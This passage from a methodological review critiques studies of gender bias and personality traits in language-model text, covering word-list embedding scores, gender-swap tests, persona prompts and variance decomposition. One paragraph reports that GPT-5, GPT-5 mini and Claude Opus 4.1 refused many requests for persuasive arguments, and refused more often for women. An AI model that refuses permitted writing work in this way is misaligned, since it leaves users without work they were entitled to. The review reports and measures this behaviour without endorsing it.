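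A third explanation is that the English and Hindi word lists differ. Comparing languages requires equivalent lists, and *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) extended the word test to several languages for this purpose. Kumar and colleagues describe their Hindi lists as refined translations of the English ones, but the printed lists have little in common. The English male nouns include "duke", "knight" and "wizard", while the Hindi ones include the Hindi words for algebra, hammer, cricket bat and truck. "Compassionate" is a male word in the English list and a female word in the Hindi one.

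The Hindi lists also contain grammatical gender. The male verbs have masculine endings and the female verbs have feminine ones, and two of the pairs, "went" and "came", differ only in their endings. A Hindi text with masculine verbs may therefore score as male because of its grammar. This could help explain why the baseline texts of five of the six models leaned further towards the male side in Hindi than in English.

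### What the human check tested

Three annotators read 50 pairs of texts in each language. The texts in a pair had the same occupation and gender, but only one had an assigned personality. The annotators chose which text was more gender-stereotyped, and couldn't answer "neither". By majority vote, they chose the text with a personality in 66% of the English pairs and 72% of the Hindi pairs. With 50 pairs, the margins of error run from about 52% to 78% for English and 58% to 83% for Hindi, so both results are probably better than chance. The annotators agreed fairly well, with kappas of 0.66 and 0.69.

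The check supports the claim that adding a personality makes texts look more stereotyped, but it doesn't validate the embedding score. Kumar and colleagues report how often the annotators chose the text with a personality, not how often they chose the text with the more extreme score, so the percentages don't depend on the scores.

The check also doesn't validate the score's direction, because nobody asked the annotators whether a text resembled a stereotype of men or of women. For a female persona, a text can be more stereotyped and yet further from the stereotype of men. In one of the training examples, a female data entry operator is overwhelmed by the world outside, and the correct label is "more stereotyped". A good score would move such a text towards the female side. The regression shows female personas with Dark Triad traits moving towards the male side, which makes them less stereotyped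 as women in the ordinary sense.

The thesis mentions another check, on sentences with known stereotypes. It describes male-stereotyped sentences as receiving negative scores, but by the study's definition they should be positive. This is probably a slip, but the thesis gives no figures that could settle it.

A better check would be to have readers rate each text on a scale from stereotypically female to stereotypically male, and correlate their ratings with the scores. In some of the pairs, both texts should have a personality, because an annotator forced to choose may simply pick the one with more personality.

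### Traits and stereotypes made of the same words

The most serious objection to the study is that its trait prompts and its gender score share vocabulary. Kumar and colleagues describe the male average as capturing qualities such as "assertive" and the female average as capturing qualities such as "empathetic". If a model is prompted to adopt an empathetic persona and does so, its text moves towards the female average by definition, even if the model does not associate empathy with women.

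Neither of these two words is on the printed English lists, which are odder than the description suggests. The male list includes "help", "comfort" and "support" alongside "deceive", "cheat" and "bribe", and 19 words, among them "help", "protect" and "fight", are on both lists. But the overlap is plain in the Hindi lists, and the paper appears to use one pair of averages, built from both languages, for all the texts:

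- The female nouns include art, poetry, dance, literature and sculpture, and the prompt for high openness asks for someone who loves artistic beauty.
- The male adjectives include "disciplined", "industrious" and "efficient", which also describe high conscientiousness.
- The female adjectives include "anxious", "emotional" and "sentimental", as in high emotionality, while "emotionally stable" is a male adjective.

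All three traits moved the score in the direction expected from these words, and openness and conscientiousness had the largest gaps between high and low.

One could argue that the overlap is legitimate because gender stereotypes consist largely of traits. If people think of ambition as masculine, a text full of ambition does have male-stereotyped content, even though Park and colleagues found women's language on Facebook no less assertive than men's. The score can therefore be valid as a description of the text without showing that the models are biased, since a human writer who followed the same prompt would produce the same shift.

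A stronger reply is that shared words don't explain everything. If they did, manipulative personas would have a higher male score than straightforward ones, because "deceive" and "cheat" are male words, but the English texts show no such difference. This result is equally hard to reconcile with the view that Dark Triad traits strengthen male stereotypes.

Rebuilding the two averages from matched sentences, such as "He is ambitious" and "She is ambitious", would show how much of a trait's effect comes from shared words. Every trait word would appear on both sides, so the averages would differ only in gender. If highly open personas still scored as more female, the word lists could not be the reason. But the embedding program might link art with women, so the shift could reflect its associations rather than those of the model that wrote the text.

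Comparing texts that differ only in the gender named in the prompt deals with both problems:

extra gap = (male − female, with the trait) − (male − female, without it)

The trait's vocabulary and the embedding program's associations with it should raise or lower both personas' scores by about the same amount, so most of their influence cancels out. If a gap remains between the scores, the model is probably expressing the trait differently for women and men, as Llama seemed to do with the two domestic workers.

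The published coefficients allow a rough estimate of the extra gap between male and female personas. Kumar and Gautam report Dark Triad coefficients of 0.014 to 0.018 for female personas. For all personas together, the coefficients for Machiavellianism and psychopathy are 0.020 to 0.022. The coefficients for male personas must therefore be around 0.026, which makes the extra gap about 0.01, or a quarter of a standard deviation. Neither the paper nor the thesis tests whether this gap is larger than chance would produce, and the estimate again combines high and low levels of each trait.

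## Changing only the gender in the prompt

A swap test measures how a model's output changes when only the gender in the prompt changes. The researcher sends the same model two prompts that differ only in a name, a pronoun or a word such as "female", and compares the outputs. Both prompts have the same topic and genre, so topic and genre can't explain a consistent difference between the outputs. The test also avoids a weakness of the embedding-based stereotype scores, which need a neutral zero point.

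A single pair of texts proves very little, because most models write a different text each time, even from the same prompt. Researchers therefore need many pairs. Ideally, they also include some pairs written from identical prompts to show how much of the difference is due to chance.

With enough pairs, the average difference shows how the model responds to the gender cue in that kind of prompt. It doesn't show which part of the cue mattered, since a name can also suggest age, class or ethnicity. It also doesn't show what in the model's training caused the response, or whether the response does harm. The result may also depend on whose gender changes. In the 2023 persona stories, the gender was the writer's, and word counts showed almost no gender effect. Most swap tests instead change the gender of the person the text describes or addresses.

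### Reference letters and résumés

Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, took biographies from Wikipedia, swapped the names and genders, and asked ChatGPT and Alpaca, a small open model, for reference letters. A classifier then labelled each sentence as agentic (about leading, achieving or asserting oneself) or communal (about helping and getting on with others). Letters for men had a larger share of agentic sentences, with t = 10.47 across 6,028 ChatGPT letters. If half the letters were about each gender, the conversion is

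d = 10.47 × √(1/3,014 + 1/3,014) ≈ 0.27

The difference is therefore very reliable but small. A random letter about a man would be more agentic than one about a woman roughly 58 times in 100. Alpaca's result converts to almost the same effect size, 0.26.

The individual words match the paper's title less closely. "Warm" and "emotional" were among the adjectives most typical of ChatGPT's letters for women, but "humble", "generous" and "kind" were among those most typical of its letters for men. ChatGPT also wrote the classifier's training examples, so the scores reflect ChatGPT's version of agentic language.

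*Investigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models Through Text Generation* (Soundararajan and Delany, 2024) studied single words in sentences written by ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4 and two sizes of Llama 2. Each prompt supplied an adjective that a published list codes as masculine or feminine, such as "assertive" or "sweet", and asked for a sentence about a man or a woman. Soundararajan and Delany then used odds ratios to measure whether the models added further adjectives that matched the person's gender. A ratio of 1 means that an adjective type was equally likely for men and women, and a higher ratio means that it was more likely for men.

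The odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 1.37 for masculine adjectives and from 0.81 to 1.04 for feminine ones. Soundararajan and Delany conclude that all four models show significant bias, but with 299 sentences per gender, chance alone could produce values from about 0.73 to 1.38. Of the extra adjectives that a model used more for one gender, only about half were coded for that gender in the lists, which is also close to what chance would produce. Llama 2 13B provides clearer evidence of bias, because it sometimes did not apply a feminine adjective to a man when the prompt supplied one. Given "pretty", for example, it wrote about a "handsome man".

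Later studies found that the gap depends heavily on the prompt. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a model wrote essays from biographies of women and men. With a neutral prompt, 61.0% of the sentences about men were agentic, compared with 59.1% for women. With 400 essays per gender, that difference could easily be chance (t ≈ 1.6). With a deliberately biased prompt, the shares were 63.1% for men and 28.8% for women. According to *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025), a 2024 follow-up to the reference-letter study still found imbalances in the largest models it tested, and instructions in the prompt did not reliably remove them.

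Other details of a prompt can change the effect of gender. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a candidate for a job. Women averaged 7.53 when the job advert used communal language and 6.72 when it used agentic language, while men's ratings did not change significantly.

Word lists can also miss a gender difference that a classifier finds. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had models write German résumés for every combination of 30 real job profiles and 40 names. Lists of agentic and communal words showed no consistent gender difference. The researchers then removed the names, neutralised gendered job titles and trained a classifier to guess whether the original name was female or male. It was right 82.5% of the time for GPT-4o mini, 87.7% for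 Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67.0% for Qwen3 8B, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The most useful clue to gender was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral German word for "specialist", which the models used more for women. GPT-4o mini's résumés for men more often contained *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau*, the masculine and feminine words for the same thing. Leininger and colleagues merged these two words into one form but kept it separate from *Fachkraft*. If the model mostly wrote *Fachmann* for men and *Fachkraft* for women, the merged form still revealed the gender. Incomplete neutralising may therefore explain part of the leak, and merging all three words would show how much.

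### Persuasive messages to women and men

When a prompt asks for a reference letter, the gender it specifies is that of the person described. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) instead varies the recipient's gender. The sender is "me", with no stated gender, so the study can't show whether models write differently on behalf of women and men.

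The researchers used 150 requests for personal messages and 150 for political arguments. The message prompts in each pair differed only in the word "female" or "male", as in a request for a message asking "my female coworker" or "my male coworker" to swap lunch shifts. The argument prompts ended with "targeting a female audience" or "targeting a male audience". Thirteen models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek-R1, and several Llama and Qwen models, answered in two or three sentences.

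In one example, Llama 3.3 wrote messages asking a sibling to join the user in learning a language. The message to a brother begins "Hey bro" and mentions careers and a challenge, while the one to a sister mentions quality time together and an exciting journey.

GPT-4o judged each pair on 19 categories. These included appeals to logic, emotion and authority, agentic and communal language, and tones such as direct, polite and affectionate. For each category it gave a score from −3 (much more in text B) to 3 (much more in text A). It judged every pair twice, with the texts in opposite positions, and the researchers combined the scores:

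score = ½ × (score with the female version as A − score with the male version as A)

Suppose the judge scores affection at 2 when the female version comes first and −1 when the male version comes first. The combined score is ½ × (2 + 1) = 1.5, so the female version is more affectionate. A judge that always favoured the first text by one point would give 1 both times, and the combined score would be 0.

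Across the models, messages and arguments for women tended to be more affectionate, polite, communal, emotional and focused on relationships. Those for men tended to be more direct, agentic, logical and focused on the task. Chance alone would make about 12 of the 247 tests on the messages significant, but it would not produce the same pattern across models.

The size of the gap is less clear. Pauli and colleagues plot the average differences on the judge's scale but don't list them or convert them to a standard measure such as Cohen's d. To compare models, they add up the 19 averages for each model, ignoring the signs. This total is above zero even without any gender effect, because random differences no longer cancel out. If the scores for individual pairs had a standard deviation of 1 point, 150 pairs would produce a total of about

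19 × 0.8 × 1/√150 ≈ 1.2

from chance alone. Pairs of identical prompts would have shown the real chance level. The ranking of models is more informative than the totals, and it gives no sign that newer models are more even-handed. GPT-5 had a significantly larger gap than GPT-4.1 in the messages.

For three models, refusals are a simpler measure because counting them requires no judge. GPT-5 refused to write 84.7% of the arguments for women and 69.3% of those for men. GPT-5 mini refused 64.0% and 53.3%, and Claude Opus 4.1 refused 46.0% and 40.0%. Only GPT-5's difference is clearly larger than chance. All three models were left out of the analysis of arguments because they refused so often, so that analysis doesn't reflect these differences in refusals.

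The prompts probably encouraged the models to treat women and men differently. The general instructions described the model as "a skilled rhetorician who knows how to persuade different target groups", and the argument prompts asked it to target one gender. Even "my female sibling" draws attention to gender, since most people would write "my sister". Repeating the test with ordinary names and without the rhetorician instruction would show how much of the gap remains in everyday requests.

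### Word counts, neutral words and a second judge

Pauli and colleagues checked the judge on Llama 3.3's texts. They began by counting words, which doesn't require a judge. The table shows some of the words whose counts differed most.

| Word | Texts | For women | For men |
|---|---|---|---|
| dear | messages | 12 | 1 |
| home | messages | 18 | 7 |
| support | messages | 23 | 15 |
| bro | messages | 0 | 7 |
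| family | arguments | 62 | 32 |
| empower | arguments | 35 | 4 |
| innovation | arguments | 2 | 27 |
| freedom | arguments | 14 | 35 |
| lead | arguments | 47 | 63 |

Dividing a difference by the square root of the word's total count gives a rough test of whether it could be chance. The result for "innovation" is 25 ÷ √29 = 4.6, far above the usual threshold of about 2. The results for "support" and "lead", which the paper gives as examples of communal and agentic wording, are only 1.3 and 1.5. Those two differences could easily be chance, especially since the researchers picked out the largest differences from the whole vocabulary.

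Changing the gender in the prompt changed the content of the arguments as well as their tone. When arguing against a carbon tax, Llama wrote about household budgets and single mothers for women, and about jobs in male-dominated industries for men. A judge will probably find a text about single mothers more emotional than one about jobs, even if the style is the same.

The judge might also have reacted to the gender words themselves. To test this, the researchers replaced words such as "woman" and "man" with neutral ones and had GPT-4o judge the texts again. The averages for the 19 categories kept almost the same order, with rank correlations of .991 for messages and .987 for arguments. The result for messages was almost guaranteed, because only about one message in eight contained such a word. The result for arguments is more informative, because 98% of the arguments for women and 73% of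 those for men contained one. But a uniform change in size wouldn't affect the correlation, so this check doesn't show whether gender words exaggerated the gap. A judge could still guess the intended reader from a mention of reproductive rights.

With Qwen2.5 72B as the judge, the results had rank correlations with GPT-4o's of .852 for messages and .814 for arguments. This agreement rules out a quirk of GPT-4o as the explanation, but not a stereotype that both models share.

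Human readers provide better evidence on that point. Volunteers compared the message pairs, and paid workers compared the argument pairs. For each pair, they chose which text was warmer or more emotional and which was more practical or direct, or answered "the same". On average, they agreed with the judge about the direction of both differences, but they agreed little with each other about individual pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was between 0.09 and about 0.20. (The paper prints the upper value as 20.2, presumably a misplaced decimal point.) People can therefore see the gap across many texts, but someone who receives only one might not notice it. The readers also answered only two broad questions, so their answers don't validate the 19 separate categories.

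The gender pattern also appeared when GPT-5 mini replied in the other 15 languages the researchers tested, although the prompts stayed in English. The size of the gap was unrelated to an index of gender inequality in the countries where people speak those languages.

### Rating a stranger known only by sex

In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) tested which personality traits models attribute to a person when they know almost nothing except the person's sex. They told each model that it was a hiring manager who had decided to hire "Candidate A", gave the candidate's sex, and asked it to rate the candidate on the 100 items of a HEXACO questionnaire. The items and instructions were in English, Korean, Chinese or Japanese. Because the models could answer only with numbers, the study doesn't show whether they attribute the same traits to women and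 men in free prose.

Each of the six models rated 400 women and 400 men in each language. The order of the items and the meaning of the numbers changed from run to run, so a model couldn't repeat a memorised pattern of answers. The large gender differences were all in emotionality, the trait that covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. Claude Opus 4.5's gap in Korean was the largest, at d = 2.04, and women had higher averages on all 16 emotionality items. In Korean people's self-reports, the gap is d = 0.41, about a fifth as large.

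As with the personas' questionnaire answers in PersonaLLM, a small spread makes Cohen's d misleading here. In Korean, Claude rated women 3.22 and men 2.81 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap is 0.41 points and the standard deviation was about 0.20, so d = 0.41 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.04. In human data, the standard deviation measures how much individuals differ from each other, but here it measures how much Claude's answers vary when it rates the same unknown candidate again. The human d for Korea is also 0.41, by coincidence. If Korean women's and men's scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, that d would correspond to a gap of about 0.2 points. Claude's gap would then be twice the human one, although its d is five times as large.

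Suppose a rater always gave the exact average for Korean women or Korean men. The ratings would be accurate, but d would be infinite because they would not vary within each gender. Gaps in points are therefore a better basis for comparison. The table gives d, followed in brackets by the gap in points, which is calculated from the published standard deviations. The human figures for Chinese come from Hong Kong because the source had none for mainland China.

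| Rater | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 (0.41) | 2.04 (0.41) | 1.72 (0.53) | 1.52 (0.36) |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 (0.43) | 0.93 (0.23) | 1.47 (0.42) | 1.35 (0.35) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 (0.17) | 0.64 (0.12) | 0.69 (0.24) | 0.81 (0.23) |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 (0.03) | 0.26 (0.06) | 0.52 (0.21) | 0.11 (0.03) |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 (0.06) | 0.22 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.21) | 0.32 (0.10) |
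| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 (0.02) | 0.16 (0.05) | 0.09 (0.03) | 0.18 (0.06) |
| People's self-reports | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Claude's gap was 0.41 points in both English and Korean. Its effect size (d) was higher in Korean only because its answers varied less in that language. The difference between models is more robust. The three American models had an average gap of 0.33 points, compared with 0.08 for the three models from East Asia.

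Even when compared in points, ratings of a stranger and self-reports measure different things. People describing themselves know their own habits, while a rating based only on sex can reflect only beliefs about women and men. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and say they compare only magnitudes. They defend the comparison on the grounds that both kinds of score use the same items and that differences between countries follow a similar pattern in self-reports and in ratings by others. A closer comparison would have Korean people rate the same unknown candidate, with the same instructions.

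The study also can't support its claim that learning about the hiring decision failed to reduce stereotyping. It had no condition that left out the decision, and the gap might have been larger in one. People often stereotype someone less when they have specific information about that person, but being hired is weak evidence of whether someone cries easily.

### Stories in which the model chooses the gender

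In *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories*, Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024) reversed the swap test by changing the character's personality and leaving the gender to the model. In December 2023 and January 2024, four models wrote 100-word stories about a doctor, a surgeon or a nurse, and the researchers recorded whether the character was "she" or "he". The table gives the percentage of women when the prompt didn't mention personality.

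| Writer | Doctors | Surgeons | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 36 | 100 |
| GPT-4 | 84 | 80 | 98 |
| Gemini Pro | 68 | 64 | 100 |
| Llama 2 70B | 79 | 59 | 100 |
| US workforce, 2022 | 39 | 18 | 88 |

In a further 43,200 prompts, the researchers added an adjective describing personality or seniority. Women often appeared as doctors, but when the adjective was "arrogant", "impolite" or "unempathetic", fewer than 12% of the doctors and surgeons were women in every model. At least 92% of nurses were women, whatever the adjective.

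In all four models, doctors and surgeons described with adjectives for high neuroticism were less often women. This is the opposite of the stereotype of women as anxious, and of a survey cited by Menz and colleagues in which female doctors scored higher on neuroticism than male ones. The choice of adjectives may explain this, because "angry" counted as neurotic alongside "anxious" and "tense", and it produced some of the lowest shares of women.

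### Which difference counts as bias?

These results can look biased or unbiased depending on the standard. Under the strictest standard, changing the gender should change nothing else in the text. Another standard is the difference found among people, such as the share of surgeons who are women or the gap in self-reported emotionality. A third is the difference people expect, which can be larger or smaller than the real one.

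GPT-3.5's surgeons were women in 36% of stories, which is less than an equal split but twice the share of women among surgeons in the US workforce. If readers pictured a woman only 10% of the time when they imagined a surgeon, the model would seem strikingly free of the stereotype by their expectations. Menz and colleagues report the first two comparisons and decline to say what the right share would be.

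The choice of standard can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.2's emotionality gap was about half as large in Korean (d = 0.93) as in English (1.76), so it was less biased in Korean by the standard of no difference. But the gap was 2.3 times the Korean self-report figure and only 1.8 times the American one, which makes the model look more biased in Korean. Choi and colleagues describe a general amplification when the American models work in other languages. Averaged over those three models, however, d was 1.35 in English and between 1.20 and 1.29 in the other languages. The amplification therefore comes from lower human figures, not larger gaps in the models' text. The standard also matters within one language, since Gemini's gap in English (0.80) was far from zero but smaller than the American self-report gap (0.98).

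The most defensible standard for a reference letter or a hiring decision is that changing the candidate's gender makes no difference. The biography describes what the candidate has done, so average differences between women and men are irrelevant. Wan and colleagues note that letters written by people show similar gender differences. The model may therefore be no worse than a human writer, but that doesn't make its letter fair to the candidate. A story can reasonably follow a different standard, because a writer may want the staff of a fictional hospital to have either a realistic gender mix or an equal one.

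For persuasive messages, we largely lack a human standard for comparison. Pauli and colleagues compare their results with research on how women and men speak and on the traits people associate with them. But their study varied the reader's gender, and evidence that women speak more warmly doesn't show that people write more warmly to women. A direct comparison would need messages in which people made the same request of female and male colleagues. It would also help to know which version recipients prefer, since a warmer message could seem considerate to one woman and patronising to another.

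## How much of a measured trait comes from the model and how much from the prompt

A trait belongs to a model to the extent that the model differs from other models on it consistently across prompts, topics and repeated runs. To test this, researchers have to change as much of the prompt as they can and see what stays the same, whereas a swap test changes one word and measures how the text changes. For example, Llama 3.3's Reddit comments scored as more agreeable than Claude Sonnet 4's. If Llama's essays and letters did too, it would be fair to call Llama agreeable. If the order reversed from one kind of text to another, the result would apply only to Reddit comments written under an instruction to play several users.

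### Splitting a score into parts

The usual way to test this is to treat each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + model + prompt + model-by-prompt interaction + noise

The model effect is the difference between one model's average and the overall mean, and the prompt effect is the same difference for one prompt's average. The interaction is the difference between the average for a particular model and prompt and the sum of the overall mean and those two effects. Noise is the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt on the same model.

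The table gives invented extraversion scores from 0 to 100 for two models and three prompts. Each score is an average over enough runs that noise is negligible.

| | Essay | Reddit comment | Video script | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 52 | 55 | 58 | 55 |
| Model B | 28 | 45 | 62 | 45 |
| Average | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |

Model A's effect is +5 and the essay prompt's effect is −10, so without an interaction A's essays would score 50 + 5 − 10 = 45. They score 52, so the interaction is +7. Squaring each source's effects and adding them up over the six cells gives 6 × 5² = 150 for the model (20% of the total), 4 × 10² = 400 for the prompt (54%) and 4 × 7² = 196 for the interaction (26%). Model A's text scores higher on extraversion on average, but model B's scores higher in video scripts.

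If the researcher leaves out the video scripts, the model accounts for 66% of the variation, the prompt for 23% and the interaction for 11%, even though the remaining scores don't change. The shares therefore depend on which prompts the researcher includes. This kind of calculation comes from generalizability theory, which researchers use to estimate how far a score would hold under other conditions they consider equally acceptable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying the theory to language models, calls the choice of acceptable prompts "a substantive decision, not a technical one". It also warns that agreement between repeated runs of one prompt on one model is evidence only about that prompt and that model.

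Splitting the variation into only two parts, model and prompt, hides the interaction between them. *EigenBench* (2025), which compares models on how well they follow stated values, attributes all variation to the persona except the differences between the models' averages. By that method, the prompt would account for 80% of the variation in the table.

### When the prompt assigns a persona

Explicit personas can affect a score more than any other influence. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models personas with high, moderate or low levels of characteristics linked to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers worded each persona three ways and added a condition with no persona. They ran every combination 50 times.

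In each run, the model described a typical workday in the first person and filled in a 12-item ADHD questionnaire about itself, scored from 0 to 36. Three judge models then rated the description on the observer version of the questionnaire, without seeing the persona. The table shows the average scores.

| Persona | Self-report | Observer rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.70 | 2.19 |
| Low | 1.22 | 0.35 |
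| Moderate | 18.50 | 15.60 |
| High | 29.00 | 20.00 |

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues then split the variation in scores by source.

| Source | Self-report | Observer rating |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Model | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Remainder | 6.8% | 7.2% |

The researchers chose personas from nearly opposite ends of the scale, which guaranteed that the persona would account for a large share of the variation in the measured trait. That large share therefore doesn't show that the models have almost no tendencies of their own. Similarly, telling people to whisper, talk and then shout would make their natural speaking volume look unimportant.

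The published shares make it possible to estimate what would happen with less extreme personas. Variance grows with the square of the spread, so if the personas were k times as far apart and nothing else changed, the model's share of the observer ratings would be

model share = 2.6 ÷ (89.5 × k² + 10.4)

where 10.4 is the sum of the shares for model, wording and remainder.

| Spread of the personas | Model's share |
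|---|---|
| As in the study (k = 1) | 2.6% |
| Half as wide | 7.9% |
| A quarter as wide | 16.3% |
| No difference between personas | 25.0% |

A model can therefore have a noticeable default even if its share is only 2.6%. For self-reports, however, the model's share would rise only to about 4% even if the personas did not differ.

The model's share also leaves out some differences between models, because the researchers' equation has no interaction term. With the moderate persona, the judges scored Claude's descriptions 10.0 on average and GPT-5.1's 18.6, a gap of almost a quarter of the scale. Part of that gap is counted in the remainder, which Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues interpret as variation between repeated conversations.

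Wording shows a similar pattern. Models with a moderate persona rated themselves 21.1 when the prompt described the characteristics in words and 15.1 when it gave them as numbers on a scale. With the high persona, numbers produced slightly higher scores than words. These opposite effects partly cancel out, which helps keep the overall share for wording small.

The descriptions written without a persona are the study's best evidence about the models' default output. Without a persona, the models' questionnaire scores fell between those of the low and moderate personas, but the judges found almost no signs of ADHD in these descriptions. Five psychologists who rated 20 descriptions from across the study agreed closely with the judges, but only two of those 20 were written without a persona.

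In a second experiment, the models talked with a neutral partner for 18 turns. Self-reports for the high persona stayed at about 28, while observer ratings fell from 17.5 to 14.0. GPT-5.1's ratings fell by 5.5 points and Claude's by 1.6. Ratings may have fallen because the conversation drifted to subjects where the persona had less chance to show, but the models still differed in how long they maintained the persona.

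Using three judges was sensible because scores also vary with the scorer, which the equation leaves out. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports an analysis in which several models scored the same material. On average, differences between the texts accounted for only 34.4% of the variation in scores. The rest came from some models scoring higher than others overall and from models disagreeing about particular texts.

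### When only the kind of text changes

The model accounts for a much larger share of the variation in trait scores when nobody assigns a persona. In an exploratory experiment in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4 and several from the Llama and Qwen families, wrote about 100 topics in five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog script and a neutral version. Each model wrote five texts per topic in each context, and a trained classifier scored all 22,500 texts for the Big Five traits. The table breaks down the variation in the scores.

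| Trait | Model | Context | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 37% | 49% | 14% |
| Conscientiousness | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| Extraversion | 50% | 34% | 16% |
| Agreeableness | 65% | 5% | 29% |
| Neuroticism | 42% | 43% | 14% |

These shares describe averages over 500 texts, and averaging removes most of the noise. The model would account for much less of the variation between single texts. Two of the nine models were base models, which may have increased the differences between models.

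More importantly, average scores varied very little across all models and contexts. Agreeableness had a range of only 0.7 percentage points, and neuroticism, which varied most, had a range of only 1.6. The model therefore accounts for 65% of a very small difference. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that rankings of models on such traits are "noisier than they look". The small ranges could also mean that their classifier barely responds to style. The classifier in the Reddit study used a different scale, but it separated Llama from Claude by more than a standard deviation on agreeableness.

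### Places and life events

People's behaviour also depends on where they are and what has recently happened to them. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' questionnaire answers also change with location and recent events. They used a 60-item Big Five questionnaire with scores from 12 to 60 for each trait. Because the models answered each item with a single digit, the study provides no direct evidence about traits in text.

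With a neutral prompt, the scores were fairly repeatable. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated measurements agree perfectly, ranged from 0.67 for a single test of GPT-4o-mini to 0.96 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Yu and colleagues re-ran tests that were too inconsistent, which guaranteed some of this agreement. The repeated runs also used the same prompt, so they can't show whether the baseline scores would stay the same with a different prompt.

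The researchers then placed each model in one of six locations, such as a bar or a workplace, or gave it one of six life events. A divorce lowered GPT-4o-mini's extraversion by 10.3 points and its agreeableness by 5.6. It also raised the model's neuroticism by 11.6 points, about a quarter of the possible range. Marriage or a new relationship raised Gemini's extraversion by up to 9.3 points.

But the prompts encouraged a change. They told the model to "immerse yourself fully in this situation", mentioned that the place and event might influence its answers, and included its earlier scores. A model that pretends to have just divorced is playing a character. The researchers could have tested the effect of the subject alone by asking models to write about somebody else's divorce.

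The effect of divorce also depended on the level of neuroticism the prompt assigned to the character. Divorce raised GPT-4o-mini's neuroticism score by 6.2 points when that level was low and lowered it by 2.7 points when it was high. The high-level score started at about 55 out of 60, so it had little room to rise.

The study's figures for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b are not usable. In the detailed table of life events, Claude's openness is 1.3 times the human value for all six events, and its neuroticism is 1.5 times the human value. Claude's other traits and GPT-OSS's traits are also fixed multiples of the human values, which independent measurements would not produce. The text also says that divorce raised Claude's neuroticism by over 14 points, but the table shows a slight decrease. For places, the text describes rises of up to 10 points in Gemini's openness and extraversion, but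 the table shows small falls.

### Reading a trait from internal activity

If answers change with the wording of a question, one alternative is to measure the model's internal activity as it writes. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, developed a method for this. Sun and colleagues' personality vectors were differences between two sets of weights, which stay fixed while a model writes. This method uses the temporary numbers that the weights produce for each piece of text. For each trait, it works as follows:

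1. Write three prompts, one that encourages the trait, one that discourages it and one that is neutral.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under each prompt, and average its internal activity over the answers. This gives three lists of numbers: high, low and neutral.
3. Have a judge model score the high and low answers from 0 to 100.
4. Calculate how far along the line from low to high the neutral activity lies.
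5. Go the same distance from the low score to the high score. The result is the model's trait score.

Step 4 uses a projection:

position = (neutral − low) · (high − low) ÷ |high − low|²

The dot stands for the same multiplying and adding as in cosine similarity. Suppose the low activity is (1, 1), the high activity is (5, 4) and the neutral activity is (4, 2). Then high − low is (4, 3) and neutral − low is (3, 1), so the position is (3 × 4 + 1 × 3) ÷ 25 = 0.6. If the judge gave the low answers 10 and the high answers 90, the trait score is 10 + 0.6 × 80 = 58.

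Ma and colleagues compared the method with two questionnaires and with open answers scored by a judge model, using ten variants of each. The questionnaire variants reworded every item but kept its meaning, while the variants of the other two methods used different questions about the same trait. The table shows some of the average scores, with standard deviations across the variants.

| Model and trait | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Open answers | Internal activity |
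|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, extraversion | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, agreeableness | 75.0 ± 5.9 | 88.5 ± 4.2 | 93.3 ± 0.7 | 93.4 ± 0.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, conscientiousness | 62.5 ± 6.9 | 77.7 ± 5.2 | 97.7 ± 1.9 | 86.6 ± 0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, neuroticism | 42.5 ± 10.4 | 30.6 ± 8.9 | 12.1 ± 3.1 | 32.1 ± 1.1 |

The internal method was at least as steady as the others for every trait, and sometimes far steadier. But a method can give steady scores that are wrong. The four methods disagree so much about Llama's conscientiousness that most of them must be wrong about its level, and we can't tell which from the standard deviations.

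The projection also discards information. In the invented example, the neutral activity lies off the line between low and high, and the method ignores its distance from that line. If a model's ordinary writing differs from both extremes in some other way, the score will still place it between them. The judge's preferences also affect the scores at both ends, and the "neutral" prompt may itself influence the writing.

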